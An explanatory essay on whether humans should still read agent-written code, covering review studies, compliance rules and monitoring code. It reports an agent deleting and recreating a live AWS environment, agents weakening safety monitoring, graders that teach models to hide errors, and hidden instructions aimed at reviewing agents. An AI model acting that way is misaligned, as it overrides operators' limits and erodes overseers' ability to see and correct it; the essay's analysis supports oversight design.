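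According to Amazon, a person had already read and believed the advice in the March incident that involved AI. A second reader would have helped only if they knew that the wiki was out of date. A senior engineer on that system might have known this, but a randomly chosen colleague probably wouldn't have. Amazon's remark about the spread of the mistake suggests that a staged release, or some other limit on its reach, would have been more dependable protection. Too little is public about the other three incidents to judge whether a second reader would have prevented them.

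In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working on a live system behind AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service went down in part of mainland China. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes Amazon blaming user error, specifically access controls that gave too much permission. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

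Under either explanation, a person could have stopped the deletion. Anyone asked to approve deleting a live system would have had reason to object, even without reading the code line by line. A staged release would not have prevented it, because the agent acted directly on the running system. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, though The Stack points out that the company did not say who counts as a peer.

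## What human reading still adds

The value of waiting for a human reviewer depends on how many faults the reviewer would catch, and coding agents have changed the conditions under which people review code. Newman, Bird and colleagues studied those conditions at a large international software company where most developers have AI tools (*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026). They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August.

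### What reviewers say has changed

Among respondents who could compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 71 percent said they now focus more on higher-level questions like design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. Some interviewees like this change because AI tools remove small errors before human review. Others have little choice because they receive more code than they can read line by line. Fifty-six percent of respondents also spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem.

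The survey also asked how often reviewers ran into particular problems, and whether this had changed since developers began writing code with AI:

| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
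| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Descriptions of code changes improved, perhaps because agents write longer ones, though interviewees said that they often leave out why the author wanted the change. Reviewers who don't know the code depend on asking its author, so it is a serious problem when the author can't explain it. One interviewee spent time coaching an agent through an author who merely passed the comments along. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar distance between students and their code. In its experiment, students who used ChatGPT considered 44.6 percent of the code they submitted their own, compared with 80.8 percent for students who could only use Google.

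Of all respondents, 82 percent had tried using AI for review. Most of those asked about its effects said it made their reviews better (78 percent) and faster (68 percent), but people who used it were slightly more likely than others to have trouble with the volume of reviews. Newman and colleagues suspect that overloaded reviewers turn to AI. One interviewee, for example, built a review agent because reviewing could have filled his whole working day. It is also possible that AI shortens each review but the number of reviews grows enough to offset the time saved.

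Respondents picked the two most helpful remedies from those they had used or seen. The most popular was expecting authors to check their own work, by hand or with an AI tool, before asking for review. About 41 percent had seen this, and 27 percent put it in their top two. Next came giving reviewers more context about the author's intent (36 and 26 percent), then writing down undocumented knowledge of the codebase (40 and 19 percent). This ranking favours remedies that many teams have tried. Only 12 percent had seen training or knowledge-sharing sessions on code review, but 10 percent put them in their top two, so most people who had seen them rated them highly. Assigning more people or hours did worse, with 31 percent having seen it and 11 percent putting it in their top two.

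Reviewers can't count the faults they missed, so a survey can't show whether they now miss more or whether any of these remedies helps. Only 9 percent of the people invited took part, all at one company, and they had to remember how review used to be. The interview and survey results also differ in places. Interviewees complained that authors and their agents ignored comments and repeated mistakes, while survey respondents said they met both problems less often than before. The interviewees were senior people with unusually heavy loads, so they may see these problems more often than most reviewers do.

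### Why AI comments may not help people find severe faults

It is now common to say that AI help leads reviewers to find additional minor issues but no additional severe ones. Kamalı and colleagues (2026) and Yang and colleagues both repeat this finding. It comes from a single experiment with GPT-4, which Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024).

Researchers planted 48 problems in small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. The developers started some reviews from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a list of every planted problem. The researchers passed that list off as an AI's work to imitate a perfect future tool.

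| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Time taken, average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that AI saved time. Even with the complete list, people had to check whether each comment was right.

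On average, GPT-4's reviews identified 42 percent of the planted problems. Developers who started from those reviews ended up with about 50 percent. If they had found half of the remaining problems, as people working alone would have, the total would have been about 71 percent. They kept 89 percent of GPT-4's comments and mostly looked at the lines it had pointed to, so they added little of their own.

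By one estimate, Claude Opus 5 and a human reviewer would together catch about 82 of every 100 bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, against 72 for Opus 5 alone. That estimate assumes that the person searches independently. A person who sees the AI's comments first may add far fewer than ten extra bugs per 100. Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished. The only drawback is losing any time the AI's review might have saved the person.

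Developers may not want to work that way. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), researchers gave developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar two versions of a tool. One opened with an AI review, and the other answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the AI-led version, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment did not measure how many faults they found.

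The word "severe" in the original finding also needs some care. Two outside developers rated the planted problems at 2.2 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.6 for the extra issues that GPT-4 raised, but they agreed only weakly with each other. Most of the planted problems made code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating it, rather than making it behave wrongly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about faults that cause incidents.

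There seems to be no published replication with models from 2025 or 2026. A newer model would probably give reviewers a better list to start from, and people accept good comments, as the third group did. The reviewer and model together would then find more faults, but the reviewer might still contribute hardly any of them. Over-reliance of this kind is common outside programming too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

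If people look where the AI points, the subjects it comments on matter. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, compared the subjects of human and AI review comments at Meta. Security made up 19.1 percent of human comments and 2.0 percent of AI comments, while correctness made up 44.4 percent and 25.5 percent. The comparison is unfair to the AI because the human sample contained only comments that led to a code change, while the AI sample included comments that code authors ignored. Among the AI comments that code authors acted on, the shares were close to those in the human sample.

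Maddila and colleagues also built a tool, Spotlight, that ranks the parts of a change that most need a person's attention. At least one of its top five findings pointed to the right place in 9.8 percent of changes with a known problem, compared with 3.0 percent for Meta's existing AI reviewer. That is a big improvement, but a reviewer who read only the top five findings would still look in the wrong place in about nine out of ten of these changes.

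### Long changes and repeated approvals

Tufano and colleagues' data suggest that problems may be harder to find in longer programs. After adjusting for the kind of problem and the type of review, the odds of finding a planted problem in a text-handling program of 426 to 509 lines were about 13 percent of the odds in a maze program of 75 to 164 lines. At that ratio, a developer who would find 80 percent of the problems in the maze program would find about 34 percent in the longer one. But the programs differed in more than length, and the experiment was not designed to test the effect of length. A proper test would give people the same fault in a short change and in a long one.

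The evidence on fatigue is weaker still. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56 percent said review drains them more than it used to, and 53 percent said they have less patience for it. These answers don't measure how many faults tired reviewers miss.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs that people get careless with practice. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public GitHub projects during 2025. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so the reviewers did not become more lenient in general.

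Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer who had merely learned to trust an agent would approve more but keep reading as closely. But better code also gives a careful reader less to comment on, and the agents received updates during the year. The researchers found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and not with the date, but the two are hard to separate because they increase together for any one person. The study is some evidence of rubber-stamping in public projects, but it is not conclusive.

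The case for merging first depends on d, the chance that a reader catches a fault. A company could roughly measure d directly by occasionally planting a known fault in a change, blocking the merge, and recording whether the reviewer notices. If reviewers caught 30 of 60 planted faults, the true rate would probably lie between 37 and 63 percent. Repeating the test every few months would show whether reviewers were getting careless, and using both long and short changes would show how much size matters.

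### What a team learns by reading

Reading code also keeps a team able to judge later changes. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software "cognitive debt". The team's members need to understand enough between them to change the system safely, though she points out that nobody ever had to understand all of it. They may lose that shared understanding when they accept code that they would once have had to work out for themselves.

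People who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data, so a team that stops reading code may run short of qualified reviewers. Suppose a developer has to review 50 changes to the online shop's payment code before she can judge one alone. If the code gets 200 changes a year and people review all of them, up to four newcomers a year could learn it. If people review only 20, one newcomer would need two and a half years, and a system that sorts changes by risk would probably send those 20 to the existing expert.

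Experts' work was already shifting toward review before agents became common. Xu (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, found that after GitHub Copilot arrived, core developers of open-source projects reviewed 6.5 percent more code and wrote 19 percent less of their own.

Adams and colleagues briefly acknowledge that Meta's RADAR system could reduce what people learn from each other. They consider the trade-off favourable for now because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. This is plausible, since people learn little from the deletion of unused code. But they base the conclusion on a network analysis whose results they do not report. They also expect that the balance may shift as RADAR takes on more changes.

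Reviewers' own reports are mixed. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62 percent said that review now feels less like mentoring, and 50 percent found it less useful for learning new ways to write code. They split 43 to 38 percent on whether it had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase, which is too close to call. Reports from practitioners are more negative. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) collects accounts in which the volume of AI-written code weakens review as a way to share knowledge. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on online posts for a theory in which shallow reviews reduce the skill that later reviews require. These are useful hypotheses, but people unhappy with a change are more likely to write about it.

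Few researchers have measured understanding directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur and colleagues (2026) had students build websites and then tested them on their own code. Students who worked with a coding agent did worse than those who used a chatbot at recalling names in the code, recognising pieces of it and saying what a function was for. The two groups did about equally well at predicting how a change to the code would affect the website, though the researchers suspect those questions were too easy. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that the study had 54 participants, and that none of the 95 earlier code comprehension experiments covered by a published survey had tested people on code they wrote themselves.

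These students wrote the code, and nobody seems to have run a matching test on reviewers. A fairly simple version would have one group review changes to an unfamiliar program for a month and another read only an agent's summaries, then ask both groups to repair the program.

### Monperrus, Laycock and Houck

Monperrus holds that agents can serve every purpose of review. He also argues that having agents write code and people approve it is the worst arrangement, because the wait for approval cancels the gain in speed and tired reviewers provide only the appearance of a check. As agents improve, fewer faults remain that only a person would catch, but reading the code takes as much of a person's time as ever. At some point reading stops being worthwhile, and he thinks this is already true of most changes.

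His argument about cost is strong for routine work. Suppose that 5 percent of changes contain a fault and that a person catches 10 of every 100 faults in addition to those an agent finds, as in the estimate from Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Catching one extra fault then means reading 200 changes, which costs $8,000 at 20 minutes a change and $2 a minute. Reading is worth it for payment code, where a single fault can cost far more, but not for most internal tools.

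Other parts of his case are weaker. He calls agent reviews "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable", but Anthropic's take about 20 minutes. Three reviews by the same model also find more bugs than one, which could not happen if the model always gave the same answer. He suggests requiring several different agents to agree to reduce missed faults, but mixing models hardly helped in Yang and colleagues' tests. He also concedes that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, a danger human reviewers do not face.

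On shared knowledge, he answers that agents can explain the code whenever someone asks. But the students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment could presumably have asked their agent about any function, and they still knew less about their code. The explanations may also be wrong, since *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents can struggle to understand code.

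In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (September 2026), Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argued that teams had been using review for jobs that other methods do better. Feedback is most useful close to the decision it concerns, so it makes little sense to discuss a design after somebody has built it. She would have people work in pairs to share knowledge, agree on the architecture together at a whiteboard, and leave style and known security problems to automated checks. People would still review some code, such as fundamental changes to the architecture or anything the team feels unsure about.

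Only 3.6 percent of the human comments that led to a change at Meta concerned design, which supports her view, although some design comments may have led to a conversation or an abandoned change instead. Newman and colleagues also found that the early discussions she wants are becoming rarer. Agents make it so easy to build a first version that people skip them. In the paper's results table, 44 percent of reviewers said that authors now discuss designs with them less before submitting code, and 20 percent disagreed. (The paper's text gives 56 and 15 percent.)

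Laycock's alternatives take time too, and she doesn't estimate how much. Google's developers spent about three hours a week on review, and pairing all day takes far more. Her rule that people should review whatever the team feels unsure about also requires somebody who knows enough to be unsure, and an author who cannot explain a change may still feel confident in it.

Brian Houck, who wrote the Engineering Enablement piece Laycock was replying to, fears that teams will lose their understanding through a series of sensible decisions. Each decision saves a little time by skipping review of a low-risk change, but together they remove one of the main ways people learn the system. Risk scores do not account for this because they rate each change separately. Houck would automate routine checks, keep changes small and well explained, and judge review partly by whether junior developers are learning.

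The outage at Horthy's company, HumanLayer, is the kind of failure Houck has in mind, but it is a single case, and Houck does not measure how often such failures happen. Laycock could also cite the survey against Houck, since mentoring declined at a company where people still review a great deal of code. Requiring a review therefore does not guarantee that anyone learns from it.

Houck's concern is also not a reason to delay a merge. A reader has to find a serious fault before it does harm, but can learn how the payment code works just as well a week later. A team could therefore let low-risk changes merge and set aside time for newcomers to read whole areas of the code with someone who knows them. This would address much of his objection if the team kept it up when busy.

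### Reading plans instead of code

Many of these proposals move people's attention from the code to the plan. A reviewer who asks about the courier's usual response time at the planning stage can have the answer written into the plan, for example as a rule that the timeout must allow 99.9 percent of normal calls to finish. Agents can then write a test for that rule and check later changes against it.

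A small set of tests in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows why knowledge of the business matters in code review. Claude found all five planted bugs every time when they were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years. When the bugs could be recognised only by knowing the business, and the AI reviewers had no specification, detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the bug and the model. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs of one test, the AI reviewer questioned whether the data were in order but called the method correct. A sentence in a specification could have named the right method.

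Reading plans may also catch more faults per minute than reading code, even if it catches fewer in total. Suppose a plan takes a fifth as long to read as the code, and a reader notices the same share of the faults visible in each. Reading plans is then faster per fault caught if over 20 percent of all faults are visible in the plan. Nobody seems to have published that percentage for agent-written code. It is probably high when requests are vague, and low when requests are clear and most faults come from agents' mistakes in carrying them out.

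An agent may not follow a plan, even a good one. Maddila and colleagues call the difference "drift", which includes ignored requests and changes nobody asked for. Their system infers the developer's intent from the conversation with the agent, has a model describe the finished code without seeing that conversation, and scores the mismatch from 0 to 100. For the shop, it might detect that the agent had set the timeout but also added retries. In a test on 118 changes, the system was good at recognising perfect matches and complete failures. It put only 35 percent of the changes that people judged to have moderate drift in the right category, though its mistakes were usually small.

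Authors who saw their drift score reduced it by 5.76 points more between versions than authors who didn't. The effect is small, and the first group had chosen to use the new interface, so they may have been more motivated to begin with.

Meta also lets some authors use these signals to review their own changes and merge them without waiting for a colleague. The company has attributed no defects to these changes, but engineers reverted 0.33 percent of them, compared with 0.17 percent of ordinary ones, a difference of between one and two reverts per 1,000 changes. Only 78 authors a week completed these self-reviews in late spring, so a handful of reverts could explain the difference.

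## Changes that still need a person's approval

For most code, a company can decide whether anyone reads a change before it merges. Outside rules limit that choice for some code, so Meta has RADAR send any change covered by financial-reporting law to a person. These rules include the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the payment card standard PCI DSS and the software supply-chain standard SLSA. Of the three, only SLSA clearly requires two people to agree to a change before it merges.

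| Rule | Who must approve | When | Is an agent's approval enough? | Can review follow the merge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Whoever the company's own controls name | Usually before release | The law doesn't forbid it, but the auditor may object | Perhaps, if it finds errors before they reach the accounts |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1, code review | If people do the review, someone other than the author, then management | Before release | Probably, as an automated review | Yes, if it comes before release |
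| SLSA Source Level 4 | Two authorised people | Before the change enters a protected branch | No, though some automation can be exempt | No |

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the auditors

*Management assessment of internal controls*, govinfo's official text of section 404, requires a public company's annual report to include management's assessment of the company's controls over financial reporting. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also report on that assessment. The section affects programmers, although it doesn't mention code, because programs calculate the revenue, tax and debts in the accounts, and a person who can secretly change those programs can change the totals.

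The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for these auditors. Its *AS 2110* lists unauthorised program changes among the risks an auditor should understand. It also lists IT staff having more access than their duties require, which undermines "segregation of duties", the principle that no single person should control a whole process.

Each company then designs its own controls. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, gives examples in its handbook *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025). In one, business and IT managers approve a change before work on it starts, and someone tests it before release. In another, a program releases the change once the required approvals are on record. KPMG also suggests that people who develop a system shouldn't be able to release changes to it. A manager could give all these approvals without opening the diff, so a company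 can satisfy its auditor that a person authorised a change even if nobody read the code.

An agent could perhaps approve some of these changes. KPMG describes AI performing controls on its own in place of manual ones, though management remains responsible for the result. But KPMG also describes automated IT controls as working the same way each time. An agent reviewer can object to a change on one run and approve it on the next, and a model update can alter its behaviour even if nobody at the company changes the settings. Rewind's design, in which a fixed program turns the agents' findings into a verdict, is easier to explain to an auditor, but the findings can still vary.

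Accounts without misstatements don't show that a company's agent works, either. PCAOB's *AS 2201* requires an auditor to test a control directly, because its effectiveness "cannot be inferred from the absence of misstatements". RADAR's low incident rate is weak evidence for the same reason. Planting known faults and counting how many the agent catches would be a more direct test.

The same standard gives some support to review after merge, because it recognises "detective" controls, which find errors after they occur. Suppose the online shop merges the change that leaves tax out of delivery prices on 3 March. If a reviewer notices the error on 20 March, the shop can correct its records before the quarter ends. If nobody reads the change until May, the shop may already have published wrong figures. Comparing the tax collected each day with the tax expected would probably be a more reliable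 detective control than reading code. However, KPMG's examples of change approval all come before release, so a company that wants to rely on later review should discuss it with its auditor first.

Most companies judge their controls by a framework from COSO, a group of accounting and finance organisations. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* summarises COSO's 2026 advice, which is to match the amount of human review, approval and segregation of duties to the risk of each use. This supports sorting changes by risk, but each company still has to justify its choice of which changes need a person's approval.

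### Payment card software

PCI DSS, which applies to companies that handle payment card data, requires them to have their custom software reviewed for security weaknesses before release. The review can use "either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both", according to the text of version 4.0.1 reproduced on the unofficial site WithPCI in *6.2.3 Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released*.

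WithPCI also reproduces requirement 6.2.3.1, which sets stricter conditions, but only for reviews done by people. The reviewer must know secure coding and cannot be the code's author, and management must approve the change before release. A person with formal responsibility for releases counts as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

Oddly, this means a company that relies on human reviewers needs an independent reviewer and a manager, while one that relies on automated review needs neither. The drafters may have had security scanners in mind, which apply fixed rules regardless of who wrote the code. An agent reviewer is also "automated", but these two requirements don't settle whether an assessor should accept one.

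Some advice to companies is stricter than the text. SecurityMetrics, a security company, says in *Code Reviews* (updated November 2026) that a review can be manual or automatic but someone other than the author must do it. It cites an old requirement number, and the current text applies that condition only to manual reviews. If an assessor takes the same view as SecurityMetrics, the company being assessed would have to show that its reviewing agent is separate from the one that wrote the code.

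Because review is due by release rather than by merge, a team that releases once a month can merge first and review during the month. A team that releases every merge within minutes doesn't have that time. Requirement 6.5 separately covers approval of changes to live systems, so passing an automated code review doesn't by itself clear a change for release.

### Two people under SLSA

SLSA is a voluntary standard that lets software producers show their customers how they protect code from tampering. Level 4, the highest level of its source requirements, requires "two or more trusted persons" to agree to a change before it enters a protected branch. SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. An agent therefore can't be one of the two, and a review after merge doesn't meet the requirement. The approval must also cover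 the final version, so someone has to review any edits the author makes during review.

A team can still merge some code before people read it, because it chooses which branches to protect. It could let agents merge freely into a working branch and require approval from two people only when code moves to the release branch. This postpones the reading without reducing it, and the reviewers may face a month of changes at once.

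SLSA also allows a standing exception for "trusted robots", such as Dependabot, a program that updates the outside packages a project uses. These robots must work in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person may be able to influence their identity or code. Exempting a general coding agent would let one engineer change the product without anyone else's agreement, which Level 4 is meant to prevent. This is true even if no engineer can alter the agent's own program alone, because the agent does whatever an engineer asks.

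### Two agents and one engineer

Suppose an engineer at the shop asks an agent to add the two-second timeout. A second agent approves the pull request, and the engineer clicks merge without reading it.

The engineer who requests a change should count as its author, even though the agent wrote every line. These rules exist partly to stop one person from altering a program alone, and a dishonest engineer can have an agent write a back door. If the agent counted as the author, the engineer could act as the independent reviewer of their own request.

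The second agent isn't necessarily independent either. Besides sharing blind spots with the first agent, it may be under the engineer's control. If the engineer can edit its instructions, they can tell it to ignore certain files. If they can run it again after a rejection, they can keep trying. For example, an agent that rejects a bad change 80 percent of the time will approve it at least once in five independent runs with a probability of:

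1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent

The shop could prevent this by stopping the engineer from changing the review instructions and allowing only another person to lift a rejection.

Under SLSA Level 4, this change lacks one approval whether the shop counts the engineer or the agent as the submitter. If the engineer is the submitter, another person must review the change. If the agent is, two people must review it, and the engineer can be only one of them. Under PCI DSS, the second agent's approval might count as an automated review, but the engineer's click can't count as a manual one. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, whether the merge is allowed depends on the shop's own controls. If they require a colleague's approval, the merge violates those controls even if the timeout is correct.

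If the checkout then fails, the agents can't be held responsible. The engineer is responsible for merging unread code, and the manager who allowed merges on an agent's approval is responsible for that policy. Blaming only the engineer would be unfair if the company gave them forty such changes a day. Putting a person's name on the approval isn't enough if that person can't judge the change. An engineer who doesn't know the courier's usual response time, for example, can't judge the timeout. Under AS 2201, a control is deficient if the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do it well. Who would pay damages depends on contracts and the law.

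Open-source projects have started to write their own rules for AI-assisted contributions. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74 percent required human involvement. Some projects make the contributor responsible for understanding and maintaining whatever the AI wrote.

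### How GitHub's settings decide the case

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but it identifies authors by account. If an agent works through an engineer's account, GitHub records the engineer as the author, and someone else must give any required approval. If the agent has its own account, the engineer may be able to approve the work they requested. GitHub prevents this for Copilot by not counting the approval of the developer who assigned the task, but it may have no record of who instructed another company's agent.

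In September, GitHub announced a feature that lets an agent reviewer's approval count. If the shop requires one approval, turning the feature on lets the engineer merge as soon as the second agent approves, instead of waiting for a colleague. The shop could also turn it on only for documentation and still require a person to approve changes to the checkout. GitHub can also require approval from named owners of particular files, and it can require someone other than the person who made the latest update to approve it.

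GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* is more cautious than these settings allow teams to be. It recommends agent review as "a prerequisite, not a replacement" for human review. The human reviewer should then follow the most important path through the code from input to output, because a person knows about past incidents and operating limits that the project doesn't document.

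Auditors' views on agent approvals seem unsettled. Vanta sells software that checks whether a company's settings meet the requirements of SOC 2, an audit of security controls that business customers often request. In a post on Vanta's user forum, *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, RK asked whether anyone had passed such an audit with no human approver for some changes, and how to stop Vanta's tests from flagging every automated merge as a failure. One post is little evidence of what auditors will accept, but it shows that companies are considering AI-only approval before they know whether it will pass an audit.

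### What AI companies do with their own code

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have each published something in 2026 about reviewing AI-written code, but the accounts cover products and single teams rather than whole companies.

| Company | What the account covers | Role of human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Code Review tool, which it also uses internally | The tool comments and leaves approval to a person |
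| OpenAI | Lopopolo's team | Optional before merge, and most human reading comes afterwards |
| Google | One team in the Office of the CTO | People approve, sometimes on condition that tests pass |
| Microsoft | Advice from GitHub, which it owns | Agents review first, then a person |

*When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes how the author's team at Google reviews code. The team works across distant time zones, and waiting for a colleague to wake up could add a 12-hour delay. Reviewers can therefore approve a pull request before its tests finish, on condition that the tests pass. Each pull request comes with an AI-written guide to what changes, what might break and how risky it is.

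Conditional approval is reasonable if the code doesn't change afterward. But if a test fails and the author edits the code until the test passes, the reviewer has only approved an earlier version. That wouldn't meet SLSA's rule about the final version unless someone reviewed the edits.

GitHub's advice is for its customers and doesn't show what Microsoft requires of its own engineers. Anthropic's description of its tool also doesn't show how many of the company's merged changes a person has read.

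### Code that trains, tests or monitors AI systems

A fault in a monitoring program can hide other faults, because people rely on the program to find them. The shop's checkout is different because a fault there usually shows up elsewhere, such as in an alert or a customer's complaint.

Suppose an AI company runs a monitor that catches 90 percent of its agents' harmful actions. An agent tidies the monitor's code and accidentally makes it skip one type of tool, which accounts for 30 percent of those actions. The monitor now catches 63 percent and misses 37 percent, up from 10 percent. Alerts fall by 30 percent, which looks as if the agents are behaving better. A staged release wouldn't help if the team judged it by the number of alerts, because the faulty version would seem safer than the old one.

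Tests of AI models can fail in the same way. If a program counts a crashed test as a pass, the company may release a model it would otherwise have held back. In training code, a faulty grader that rewards a model for hiding errors teaches the model to hide them, and reverting the grader doesn't undo what the model has learned. If that model then writes or reviews the next grader, the original fault can affect the code meant to correct it.

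Agents also have a conflict of interest when they edit the systems that monitor them, even if they intend no harm. An agent told to make a slow task finish may find that a monitor is slowing it down. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission to do so.

The case for human approval is therefore stronger here than for most code with the same chance of a fault. But a rule covering all code related to training or testing models would recreate the review queue, because that is a large share of the code at an AI company. A more useful rule would require approval only for changes that could reduce what people can see or stop. Changing which actions a monitor records would need special approval, but changing a colour on its chart would not. After each change that needs approval, the team should also plant a known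 harmful action and check that the alarm goes off, because a reviewer may miss the same error that the agent missed.

### When approval becomes a formality

The main objection to mandatory approval is that people with too much to approve stop checking. Boonstra saw this on her own team, where a stream of small requests led developers to click "Approve" by reflex. Yu and colleagues found signs of the same habit in public projects. The guidance in PCI DSS describes code review as tiring and recommends reviewing small amounts of code at a time and paying attention to reviewers' workloads. An approval given without checking can be worse than none, because it records a review that never happened and may persuade others not to look.

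At Anthropic's figure of 30,000 merged changes a day, approving every change would take reviewers 2,500 hours a day, even at five minutes each. If each person reviewed for no more than the four hours a day that Fagan allowed, the company would need 625 reviewers.

Supporters of mandatory approval can reply that it should cover only a short list of protected changes. If 1 percent of those 30,000 changes were on the list, 38 people could review them at half an hour each. The reviewers could also be people who know the code, which matters more than how many people approve the change.

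Vercel's results partly support this reply. With fewer changes to read, its reviewers raised security concerns more often, but the share of high-risk changes they approved with little scrutiny did not fall. Reducing the load seems to help reviewers who were already trying to read carefully, but it may do little about those who weren't.

A short list also tends to grow, because each incident gives managers a reason to add another kind of change and nobody gets much credit for removing one. Amazon's reported rule that senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes shows how broad these additions could be. A company could give every entry an expiry date and renew it only if reviewers had found real problems in that kind of change, or if a single missed fault would be disastrous.

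The list of changes that require approval needs protection from people in a hurry. Under SLSA, a team that switches off a required control to clear a backlog can no longer claim that the control has been continuously in force, and it has to restart that claim from a later version of the code. The team can still switch the control off, but customers who check its records can find out.
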